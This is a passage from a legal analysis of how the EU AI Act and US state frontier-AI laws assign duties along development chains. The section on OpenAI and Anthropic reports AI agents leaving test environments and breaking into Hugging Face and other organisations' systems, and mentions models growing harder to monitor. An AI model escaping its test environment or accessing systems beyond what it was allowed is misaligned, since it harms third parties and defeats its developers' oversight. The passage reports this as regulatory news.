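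The rule does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components public under a free and open-source licence, unless the part is a general-purpose model. Suppose Tallis adds an open-source program that turns CVs into tables, and the program mishandles career breaks. Its author doesn't have to give Tallis documentation, warn it about known faults or help with testing, though a recital encourages such authors to publish standard documentation. Tallis would have to test the program itself or buy one from a supplier that must sign an agreement.

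Norrland's model is general-purpose, so this exemption does not cover it. Read literally, the Article requires Norrland to sign an agreement with Tallis, a company it has never heard of. Norrland could attach standard terms and a package of documents to the download, but it is unclear whether clicking "accept" would create the agreement the Article requires. This matters because a free and open licence can release Norrland from its separate duty to document the model for firms that build on it.

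### Whether the recruitment firm can complete its file

Where that separate duty applies, model providers must prepare two sets of information. Annex XI lists what they must give the AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XII, which is much shorter, lists the minimum they must give firms that integrate the model into their own systems.

| Information about the model | Authorities (Annex XI) | Firms building on it (Annex XII) | Use in Tallis's file |
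|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size, input and output formats | Yes | Yes | Describing the system |
| Type and origin of training data, and how the developer cleaned them | Yes | Yes | Data governance |
| Amount and main characteristics of the data, and how the developer selected them | Yes | Not listed | Judging whether the data are representative |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases | Yes | Not listed | Examining bias |
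| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | Not listed | Describing how the system was developed |
| Computing resources used in training | Yes | Not listed | Describing how the system was developed |
| Evaluation results and adversarial testing, for systemic-risk models | Yes | Not listed | Assessing risk |

The authority supervising Tallis could therefore ask Norrland how it had looked for bias in the training data, while Tallis might have no right to the same answer under Annex XII. But the Act also requires the information given to downstream firms to be good enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. If Tallis cannot examine bias without knowing Norrland's methods, it could argue that the shorter list in Annex XII is only a minimum.

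In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through this problem with a bank's software developers and compliance staff. They imagined a system that uses another company's model, without fine-tuning, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. They turned the legal requirements into a checklist of questions for the system's provider and concluded that the provider would struggle to get some of the technical information from the model's supplier. Commercial secrecy limits access to information about closed models, and even open models can be hard to interpret. They have not yet tested the checklist empirically, so the work identifies likely gaps but does not show how often real firms fail to fill them.

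Tallis could complete much of its file alone. It controls the logs, the instructions and the tools for human oversight, and it can test how the finished chatbot behaves. Suppose it submits 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the applicants' names, and the chatbot shortlists 310 with one set of names and 240 with the other. Tallis has found a serious fault without Norrland's help. It could then change the ranking method, or drop the model, without learning whether the fault came from Textgrove's web pages or Finch's interview transcripts.

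Tallis could not do the same for the history of the data, which both the technical file and the data rules in Article 10 cover. For systems developed without training, the data rules cover only the test data, so Tallis might argue that its own development involved no training. But the chatbot contains a trained model, and the argument would look even weaker if Tallis had commissioned the fine-tuning from Finch. If an authority rejected the argument, Tallis could copy whatever the upstream companies had published into its file, but it could not vouch for any of it.

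### Contracts and the code of practice

People usually reply that contracts can cover what the annexes leave out. This works reasonably well when Tallis buys access from one large developer, which risks a fine if it refuses to sign.

Longer chains are more difficult. Schnurr's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), describes a system whose AI agents use several companies' models and call outside web services while running. The high-risk provider may not know who all its suppliers are, and the operator of a web service may not know that a recruitment tool is using it. Schnurr proposes passing information down the chain, with each company making agreements only with its direct suppliers. That is more practical than asking Tallis to find everyone, but Article 25 largely doesn't specify what suppliers further up owe each other, so if Finch never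 asked Norrland for information, Finch would have none from Norrland to pass on.

Even a known supplier can refuse some requests for information. It has to provide only what is necessary for a particular legal duty, and a recital protects its trade secrets. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could instead show the most sensitive material, such as data sourcing or security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party. This might satisfy both sides, but he acknowledges that Article 25 currently provides no stand-alone legal basis for either option.

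Schnurr also proposes letting suppliers avoid the duty to sign by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and accepted it. This is hard to reconcile with the final text. When legislators rewrote both cooperation rules in 2026, they kept an opt-out for earlier providers of systems but included none for suppliers of parts. His paper predates the formal adoption of those changes. It is part of a series by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how far such duties reach, gave the series support or input.

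The code of practice for general-purpose models helps with one weakness of the annexes. Developers that sign its transparency chapter promise to answer further requests from downstream firms for information necessary for compliance, normally within fourteen days. But signing is voluntary, and the promise is subject to confidentiality and does not cover most models that qualify for the open-source exemption. A recruitment firm using a signatory's commercial model can probably get a useful answer, but one that downloaded Norrland's model may have to rely on Article 25 and might not get a reply.

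The AI Office may also publish model contract terms, which would save small firms from negotiating from scratch. Using them would be voluntary too, and they would not make up for records that nobody had kept.

### A decision divided among modules

A company might also try to avoid the high-risk category by dividing the system itself. Suppose Brandt uses one module to extract facts from CVs, another to score skills, a third to write summaries and a fourth to offer interviews in order of score. Each module comes from a different vendor, which describes it as preparatory, even though the four together determine who gets an interview.

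The Commission's draft guidelines would classify these modules as a single system because they jointly influence a decision, according to Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*. Wesley Horion, a lawyer at the firm, thinks this effectively closes off "artificial segmentation". It probably does when one vendor sells the whole set, because that vendor is clearly the provider.

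The gap narrows but remains if Brandt connects the modules itself. The combination would be high-risk, and Brandt would probably become its provider by putting it into service for its own use. Brandt, a recruitment agency, would then need technical documentation for four products it did not make.

Even when the modules are classified together, it is still unclear who must check them after an update. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one vendor's software scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's software uses the score to set the sensitivity of alarms on the ward. The first vendor retrains its software on data from newer patients, as planned in its original assessment, so this is not a substantial modification. The alarms may now work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm software. A single vendor could make the same mistake, but it would be responsible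 for both products.

The European Commission published this guidance as a draft on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). As of early December, there were no public reports that the Commission had adopted it. Even the final version will not be binding.

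The Commission had also promised separate guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification. Its November 2025 proposal for the amending law, available from IPEX, a document exchange for EU parliaments, mentions both. The Commission had published neither by June 2026, when Schnurr described them as forthcoming. They would be the natural place to explain who is responsible for Brandt's four modules.

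### The postponed dates

The 2 December 2027 start date applies to recruitment tools and other Annex III systems. The amending law moved the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act, so its duties to cooperate and sign written agreements start on these dates too.

The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research has kept up to date.

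Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and one sale is enough to qualify. If Tallis lawfully sold the chatbot to a single agency in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to private agencies without ever completing the file. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

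The exemption is less secure if Tallis rents its model through an API. The developer could replace the model in January 2028 and change how the chatbot ranks people, even if Tallis altered nothing. The amending law does not specify whether that counts as a change to the chatbot's design. This question does not arise if Tallis uses a downloaded copy of Norrland's model, which stays the same until Tallis replaces it.

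## Exemptions for research, testing and open-source release

Tallis will eventually have to meet the high-risk rules, unless its existing version stays exempt. A university or research lab further up the chain may only ever have a few duties under the AI Act, or none at all. Four provisions could exempt it, and they differ in scope and duration.

| Provision | What it exempts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
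| Article 2(6) | Systems and models built and used solely for scientific research, and their output | When research is no longer the only purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on any system or model | When the provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service |
| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping, which do not count as general-purpose models | When the provider places the model on the market |
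| Articles 53(2) and 54(6) | Some of the duties for open-source models that are already on the market | When the model poses systemic risk, or no longer meets the conditions on licence, payment and published information |

A separate rule exempts open-source *systems*. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 2*, this exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk or subject to the Act's prohibitions or its rules on notifying users. Tallis therefore could not avoid its duties by publishing the chatbot's code.

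### Scientific research and testing before release

Article 2(6) is the only one of the four that can permanently exempt a model from the whole Act. The model must exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, interprets "sole" literally, so a developer must both build the model for research and use it for nothing else. A commercial chatbot stays under the Act even when a biologist uses it to plan experiments. Pistillo also cites Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a public release probably ends the exemption, because research is then unlikely to be the only purpose.

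Recital 109 seems broader because it would exempt people who develop *or* use a model for scientific research from model providers' duties. A scientist using a model that someone else built for general use might therefore be exempt. But recitals only explain the Articles, and Pistillo cites a line of court rulings holding that they cannot override the Articles.

The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law for the boundary between them. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented. By analogy, he would exempt small models that researchers train to display a particular fault under laboratory conditions, but not work on making a company's next model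 more capable.

The analogy is more useful for judging a model's purpose than its scale. A university could use 4 × 10^23 operations to train a model only to study how language models learn, and nothing in the Act suggests that the scale alone would make this unscientific. As Pistillo acknowledges, EU data protection law also defines scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court adopted that definition, more corporate research would qualify, but a model that its developer also meant to sell would still fail the "sole purpose" test.

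Article 2(8) exempts the training and testing of a model from the AI Act until the model is on the market or the system is in service, even if the company intends to sell it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law, such as data protection, applies throughout. Article 3(63) overlaps with this exemption by excluding models still in research or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model, so nobody has a general-purpose provider's duties for them. Under Recital 97, a model is excluded only if it is used solely for research, development and prototyping before release.

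When these two exemptions end, the new provider has to account for work it did while exempt. For instance, it has to summarize its training data, which it may have collected years before release. A university that kept no records because it had no duties would have trouble writing that summary.

For systemic-risk models, some duties begin even earlier. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training starts, and the provider must assess risks throughout a lifecycle that begins with the large training run. Pistillo adds that companies signing the code of practice's safety chapter promise to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. These duties and commitments are hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything before release. One possible reading is that the duties apply only to models that reach the market, but cover their earlier development too,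 so a developer that abandoned its model partway through would never have had them.

### When internal use counts as placing on the market

The exemptions for testing mostly end at release, but a developer probably cannot keep a system exempt just by not releasing it. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU, so a company that builds a tool to rank its own job applicants puts it into service the day it starts using it.

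Models are less straightforward, because Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place a model on the market and has no equivalent provision for models a provider uses itself. Pistillo points to Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most models in serious internal use would qualify, since a model's parameters can do little until someone connects them to other software.

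The same recital exempts purely internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights, and the Commission's guidelines follow it. A university would therefore place an unreleased model on the market by using it to score applicants for admission, but not by using it only to tidy its library catalogue.

The hardest case is a developer that uses an unreleased model to help build its next one. Such use can last for months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for half a year before releasing it to the public. He argues that work on future products is not scientific research under Article 2(6), and that it would be odd for the Act to cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable models. The developer could answer that its customers would get the same service without the new model, so using the model is not "essential"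 to any product. Pistillo also concedes that treating all business use as "placing on the market" strains the ordinary meaning of that phrase and leaves little difference between it and "putting into service".

Pistillo's case is fairly strong for systems, where the Act's text mentions own use. For models, it depends on a recital that contains an exception. It is also unclear whether the Act applies when all the staff using a model work outside the EU. Pistillo suggests that it could still apply if the developer shared the system's output with colleagues in the EU who then used it.

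### What open-source release removes

Unlike the other three exemptions, the open-source exemption applies only once the model is on the market. It removes three duties and leaves the rest in place.

| Duty of the model's provider | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file for the AI Office and national authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | No | Yes |
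| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and reduction, security, incident reports | Not required of ordinary models | Yes |

Open models are exempt from some paperwork on the reasoning that anyone can inspect them. The European Commission accepts that inspection has limits, because the parameters don't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright. Developers must therefore still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data.

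To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a firm needs to integrate it. Tallis would still get some of the information in the documentation for builders if the developer were exempt, but it would not get details of how the developer cleaned the data, beyond any in the public summary.

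The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission gives a research-only limit as an example of a restriction that disqualifies a licence. Bans on redistribution also disqualify a licence, as do terms that require a further licence above a certain number of users. A developer may still require credit, or require people who redistribute the model to keep the same terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate unfairly.

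The developer also cannot charge for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A developer does not qualify if it gives the model to academics but bills companies, makes users buy support, or offers the model only on its own website with paid advertisements. Requiring users to hand over personal data generally counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. The developer may still sell optional support and premium versions. The Commission also disregards payments between microenterprises, so a two-person firm like Finch could charge another firm of its size.

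The exemption can leave a gap when another firm turns an open model into a closed one. The Commission expects an open licence to let recipients sell modified versions on proprietary terms. Suppose Finch fine-tunes Norrland's open model, using far less than a third of the original compute, and sells the result without publishing the parameters. Neither firm has to prepare a technical file, because Norrland's release was open and Finch is not a provider under the one-third indicator. Finch's customers would then have a closed model without the documentation that a closed model normally requires, although the trademark exception that Orrick describes might make Finch a provider.

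If Norrland had only sold the closed version, it would have owed that documentation. But it might have avoided the duty on its own by both releasing an open version and selling a premium one. The guidelines do not specify whether the premium version would need its own documentation.

### A university's model in a company's product

Suppose Marle University, in Belgium, trains a language model to study how such models learn grammar. The training takes 4 × 10^23 operations, enough for the model to be presumed general-purpose but far below the systemic-risk threshold. Marle publishes the parameters under a free and open licence. Tallis then replaces Norrland's model with Marle's in its recruitment chatbot and sells the new version. If Marle's release counts as placing on the market, the duties are divided as follows.

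| Date | Event | Marle's duties | Tallis's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Marle starts training | None as a provider | None |
| 1 June 2026 | Marle publishes the model | Copyright policy and training-data summary | None |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | The same, now with possible fines | None for this version |
| 2 November 2026 | Tallis sells its first copy of the new version | The same | Notice to applicants that they are talking to a machine |
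| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules begin | Read literally, also a written agreement with Tallis | All the high-risk duties, unless the exemption for systems already on sale applies |

Marle's duties begin on the day of publication because the grace period, which runs until August 2027, covers only older models. If Marle never wrote the summary, Tallis could complain to the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a channel for firms in Tallis's position.

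However, Marle might not be a provider. Placing on the market means supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university could argue that sharing its results is not commercial. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, treats non-profit organisations case by case. The factors Pistillo quotes from it include how regularly the organisation supplies such products, the products' characteristics, and the supplier's intentions. A single upload to accompany a journal article would look non-commercial, but a lab that released a new version every few months for waiting industrial sponsors would have a weaker argument.

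The European Commission gives conflicting hints about whether research models are exempt. Its examples of placing a model on the market include first uploading it to a public repository, with no exception for universities. But it explains in a footnote that it removed several smaller models from the reference list behind its 10^23 threshold because academic groups or research non-profits had trained them for research only. It considered these models "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope".

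If Marle's release was not commercial, Tallis is still the chatbot's provider, but it is unclear who the model's provider is. Tallis does not fit the definition of a model provider because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The Commission could apply by analogy its rule for models supplied outside the EU and treat Marle as the provider. Marle would then acquire duties on 2 November 2026 because of a sale it had no part in and may not know about. Without that analogy, nobody would have to produce the copyright policy or the training-data summary. If Tallis had trained the model itself, it would have had to produce both from its first sale, so the gap exists only because the training and the sale were split between a university and a company.

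A research-only licence would help Marle argue that the release was not commercial, and perhaps even that research was the model's sole purpose. But if the Commission still decided that Marle was a provider, the licence would disqualify it from the open-source exemption. Marle would then have to prepare a technical file, as well as documentation for firms that want to build products with the model, even though its licence forbids this. A university that restricts companies' use of its model could therefore have more duties than one that lets them use it freely.

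EU copyright law has a separate exception for copying by research organisations, but it doesn't settle who is a provider under the AI Act.

### The dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic

The first enforcement dispute over these exemptions involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which both train, test and sell their own models. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies left their test environments. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three other organisations.

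The Commission's first formal requests for information, on 24 August, were a general round asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Citing the Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

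By late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises an article in the news outlet Rapporteur.

Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to the incidents, because they happened during testing, which Article 2(8) exempts. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that legislators never envisaged agents escaping during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

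An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposite reading, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had left the test environment and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it does little to show that the Act grants it. The Article 2(8) exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and both involve supplying it to somebody. A model that breaks into another company's servers affects that company without having been supplied to anyone. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help either, since it seems intended for planned trials.

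The Commission has another argument that looks stronger. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and a provider of a systemic-risk model must assess the model's risks throughout its lifecycle, including any later development. If an agent ran on a version of a model already on sale, the company had safety duties for that model in any setting. The argument is weaker for a separate research model that the company never released, like the one with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. The Commission would probably have to show that OpenAI was already using that model internally in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

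No formal case was open on 6 December 2026. Stanciuc reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open that month or in January. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market.

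Dividing the work did not cause the problem, whoever is right about Article 2(8). Each company developed and tested its own model and would have had the duties if they applied, so the comparison with a single company gives the same uncertain answer. Using a separate organisation could end the exemption sooner, because a first supply to a single business customer in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. A developer that sent its model to an outside testing firm would have to argue that the firm was working on its behalf and was not a customer.

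Stakeholders have asked the Commission for guidance on the research exemptions. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that it had issued any. Its 2025 guidelines quote the research exception in the definition of a general-purpose model but don't explain when research ends. The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines in light of enforcement, so its treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic may give universities their first indication of how far the exemptions extend.

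## Who counts as a developer in US state laws, South Korea and China

In the EU, a developer's duties mostly begin when it supplies a model to somebody. In California, New York and Illinois, they depend first on who trained the model, how much computing the training took and how much money the company earns.

All three laws deal with what they call catastrophic risk, so a product like Tallis's recruitment chatbot is outside their scope. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading the control of its developer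 or user.

### Two thresholds and two sets of duties

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control.

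New York legislators first wrote the RAISE Act for models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. AI Law Wiki puts the revenue threshold at $500 million, including affiliates. The Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

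Illinois's SB 315 generally tracks the other two laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The analysis below assumes that Illinois also kept California's definitions and thresholds, which is likely, but a small difference in wording could change some of the answers.

California divides the duties by size.

| Duty in California | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
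|---|---|---|
| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes, and the developer must comply with it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The same |
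| Risks from internal use | No | Regular summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the Act's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row matters most for split development. A small frontier developer must publish a report and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones, so SB 53 sets no fine for a start-up that releases a frontier model without any report. Whistleblowers at a small developer can still sue over retaliation, and the Attorney General might be able to act under another law.

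New York shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write rules. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The Illinois Act takes effect in 2027, but its transparency report requirement also starts in 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

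### When another firm does the fine-tuning

California's compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This clearly covers a company that keeps improving its own model, but it is much less clear how the count works when someone else does the later work.

Suppose Stratum trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it. Alba, an unrelated firm, downloads the model and trains it with another 2 × 10^25. If Stratum's run counts towards the total for Alba's version, that total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the version is a frontier model. Stratum has not trained a frontier model. Whether Alba counts as a frontier developer depends on a separate clause, which requires that a person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. Alba itself used only a fifth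 of that amount. If only its own computing counts, there is a frontier model but no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report or disclose an incident. If Stratum had done all the training, it would have had both duties.

A court could instead treat Stratum's computing as part of what Alba used. Under this wider reading, a student who used a single rented machine to fine-tune an open model already trained with more than 10^26 operations would also become a frontier developer. The California Legislature told courts to construe the Act liberally, which favours the wider reading, but it also wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the wider one would give duties to many people who have never trained a large model.

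The New York definition uses the same compute wording, at least in the part IRMI reproduces, so it raises the same question. New York's financial regulator could perhaps settle it by rule. None of the three states has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for modifiers. That rule also has gaps, but under it a firm like Alba at least knows what to measure.

The problem also arises above the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its model. If another company modifies the model, that company is not a frontier developer under the narrower reading, so it doesn't have to publish a report. The original developer doesn't have to publish one either, because it didn't deploy the modified version.

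### Control, investment and computing

California adds up revenue across companies under common control, however many intermediate companies separate them. A technology group therefore cannot avoid the revenue test by putting its model team in a subsidiary with no sales. If the parent earned $40 billion last year, the subsidiary is a large frontier developer from its first frontier model. The duties fall on the subsidiary, not the parent, because affiliates count only towards the revenue test.

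An investor that doesn't control the developer is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count. The money it invests doesn't count either, because investment is not revenue. A start-up could raise $3 billion, spend most of it on chips and still be a small developer.

SB 53 does not define "control". Its definition of an affiliate closely resembles the one in federal securities rules, where control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. If California courts adopted that meaning, an investor with 30 percent of the shares might have control if it also appointed most of the board or had a contractual right to veto training runs. Being the start-up's only supplier of computing would be a weaker basis for finding control. A supplier that can cut off computing has a lot of influence, but so does a bank that can call in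 a loan, and lenders don't usually count as controlling their borrowers.

It is also unclear when an acquired start-up begins to count as large, because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year. Suppose a group with $40 billion in revenue buys a start-up in March 2027. The group had that revenue in 2026 but was not the start-up's affiliate then. The Act could be read to make the start-up large on the day of the purchase or only from January 2028. The earlier date fits the Act's purpose better.

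### Selling a model

SB 53 has no rule for transferring ownership of a model. Its definition of a frontier developer covers the person who *has trained* the model, so the seller remains a frontier developer after the sale, and the buyer does not become one just by buying the model.

The seller would normally have to publish a report by the date of the sale, because the sale counts as deployment. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party, such as a buyer, use, change or copy it, or build it into other programs. (Handing a model over mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a developer can send its model to an outside testing firm without deploying it. The EU's rules are less clear on this point.) The buyer would not have to publish a report when it later opened the model to ten million people.

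Incident reporting is harder to apply. A frontier developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models within 15 days of discovering them. After an outright sale, the model is arguably no longer the seller's, and the seller would seldom be the one to discover an incident. The buyer would find out at once but has no duty to report, because it did not train the model.

The duties can differ greatly depending on whether the buyer acquires the model or the whole company, even if the same parameters end up on the same servers. If it acquires the whole company, the entity that trained the model still exists and still has its duties, and the buyer's revenue now counts towards the $500 million.

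New York's 2025 bill expressly covered transfers of a model. Someone who received full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, became the responsible developer if the seller kept none of those rights. The 2026 amendments replaced much of the bill with California's text but kept several of its original provisions, according to MultiState. If the transfer clause is among them, New York's law makes the buyer responsible after an outright sale, while California's has no such rule. Even then, a seller that kept a licence to its own model would keep its duties. If the clause is gone, New York has the same gap as California. Illinois also has that gap if it copied California's definitions.

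### Universities

California has no exemption for universities or research, but its computing threshold has mostly the same effect. Marle University's model from the earlier example, which used 4 × 10^23 operations, would need 250 times as much computing to reach the threshold.

A university that did reach the threshold could face stricter duties than a start-up, because the revenue test counts gross revenue of every kind. A research university with tuition fees, grants and a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. It would then be a large frontier developer that must publish a safety framework and could be fined, while a company with $20 million in sales would not.

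A public university might argue that SB 53 doesn't apply to it, because the Act applies to a "person" without defining the word, and courts are often reluctant to read "person" as including the state. The university could also cite California's training-data law, which expressly lists state and local government agencies among the developers it covers, as evidence that the legislature names public bodies when it wants to include them.

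New York's 2025 bill exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. As with the transfer clause, it is unclear whether this exemption survived. If it did, it covers only a university's academic research, so a university that licensed its model to a company could not count on it for the commercial work. If Illinois copied California, as assumed here, it has no such exemption.

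### A start-up, an investor and a reseller

Suppose Pell Labs, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue, trains a model with 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training takes about 97 million chip-hours and costs about $194 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pell's sales could not cover that, so Ostrand, an investor with 30 percent of the shares and no control of the board, pays for the computing. Vantry, a large software company with no stake in Pell, sells access to the model under a licence.

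| Question | California | New York | Illinois, if it copied California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Pell a frontier developer? | Yes | Yes, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Yes |
| Is Pell a large one? | No, unless Ostrand controls it | No, on the same condition | No, on the same condition |
| Does Ostrand have duties of its own? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
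| Does Vantry? | No | No | No |
| What must Pell do? | Publish the basic report and disclose incidents | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents | Much the same, but no audit |
| What if Pell sells Vantry the whole model? | Vantry gains no duties | Vantry may take over Pell's duties, if the 2025 clause survived | Vantry gains no duties |
| Main uncertainty | The meaning of "control" | The same, and which of the 2025 clauses remain | The same, and any differences in the definitions |

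Pell counts as the developer although somebody else paid, because the definition depends on who *used* the computing. Ostrand is only probably outside the definition, because a frontier developer can also be a person who "initiated the training". An investor that only funds a start-up has hardly initiated training, but one that specified the model, booked the data centre and told Pell when to begin might have. That investor would probably also need to have used the computing, which is doubtful if Pell's engineers ran everything.

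No company in this chain has to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. Vantry would have had to do both if it had trained the model itself. Part of the difference comes from the exemption for small developers, since Pell would at first have been exempt even if it had sold the model itself. But selling through a reseller can prolong the exemption. Suppose customers pay Vantry $900 million a year for access and Vantry passes 20 percent to Pell. Pell's revenue rises to about $200 million, well under the $500 million threshold. If Pell had sold the access directly, it would have passed the threshold and become a large developer the following January.

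New York's original test might have covered Pell, because the training cost far more than $100 million. Pell could have argued that Ostrand had spent the money. The amendments made that argument unnecessary.

Splitting the work can also weaken whistleblower protection. California's Act bars frontier developers from retaliating against whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Vantry is not a frontier developer, so the Act does not protect the people there who monitor how customers use the model. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

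California may close part of this gap. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a statement of 18 November, announced recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. The recommendations are not yet law.

### Most Claude models are below the threshold

A company may be able to stay under 10^26 operations without splitting its AI development across entities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, had taken fewer operations than that to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

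SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training, so it matters whether the figure includes them. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification posted on Twitter that the figure includes post-training. A reply in the same thread points out that "most" still allows for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26.

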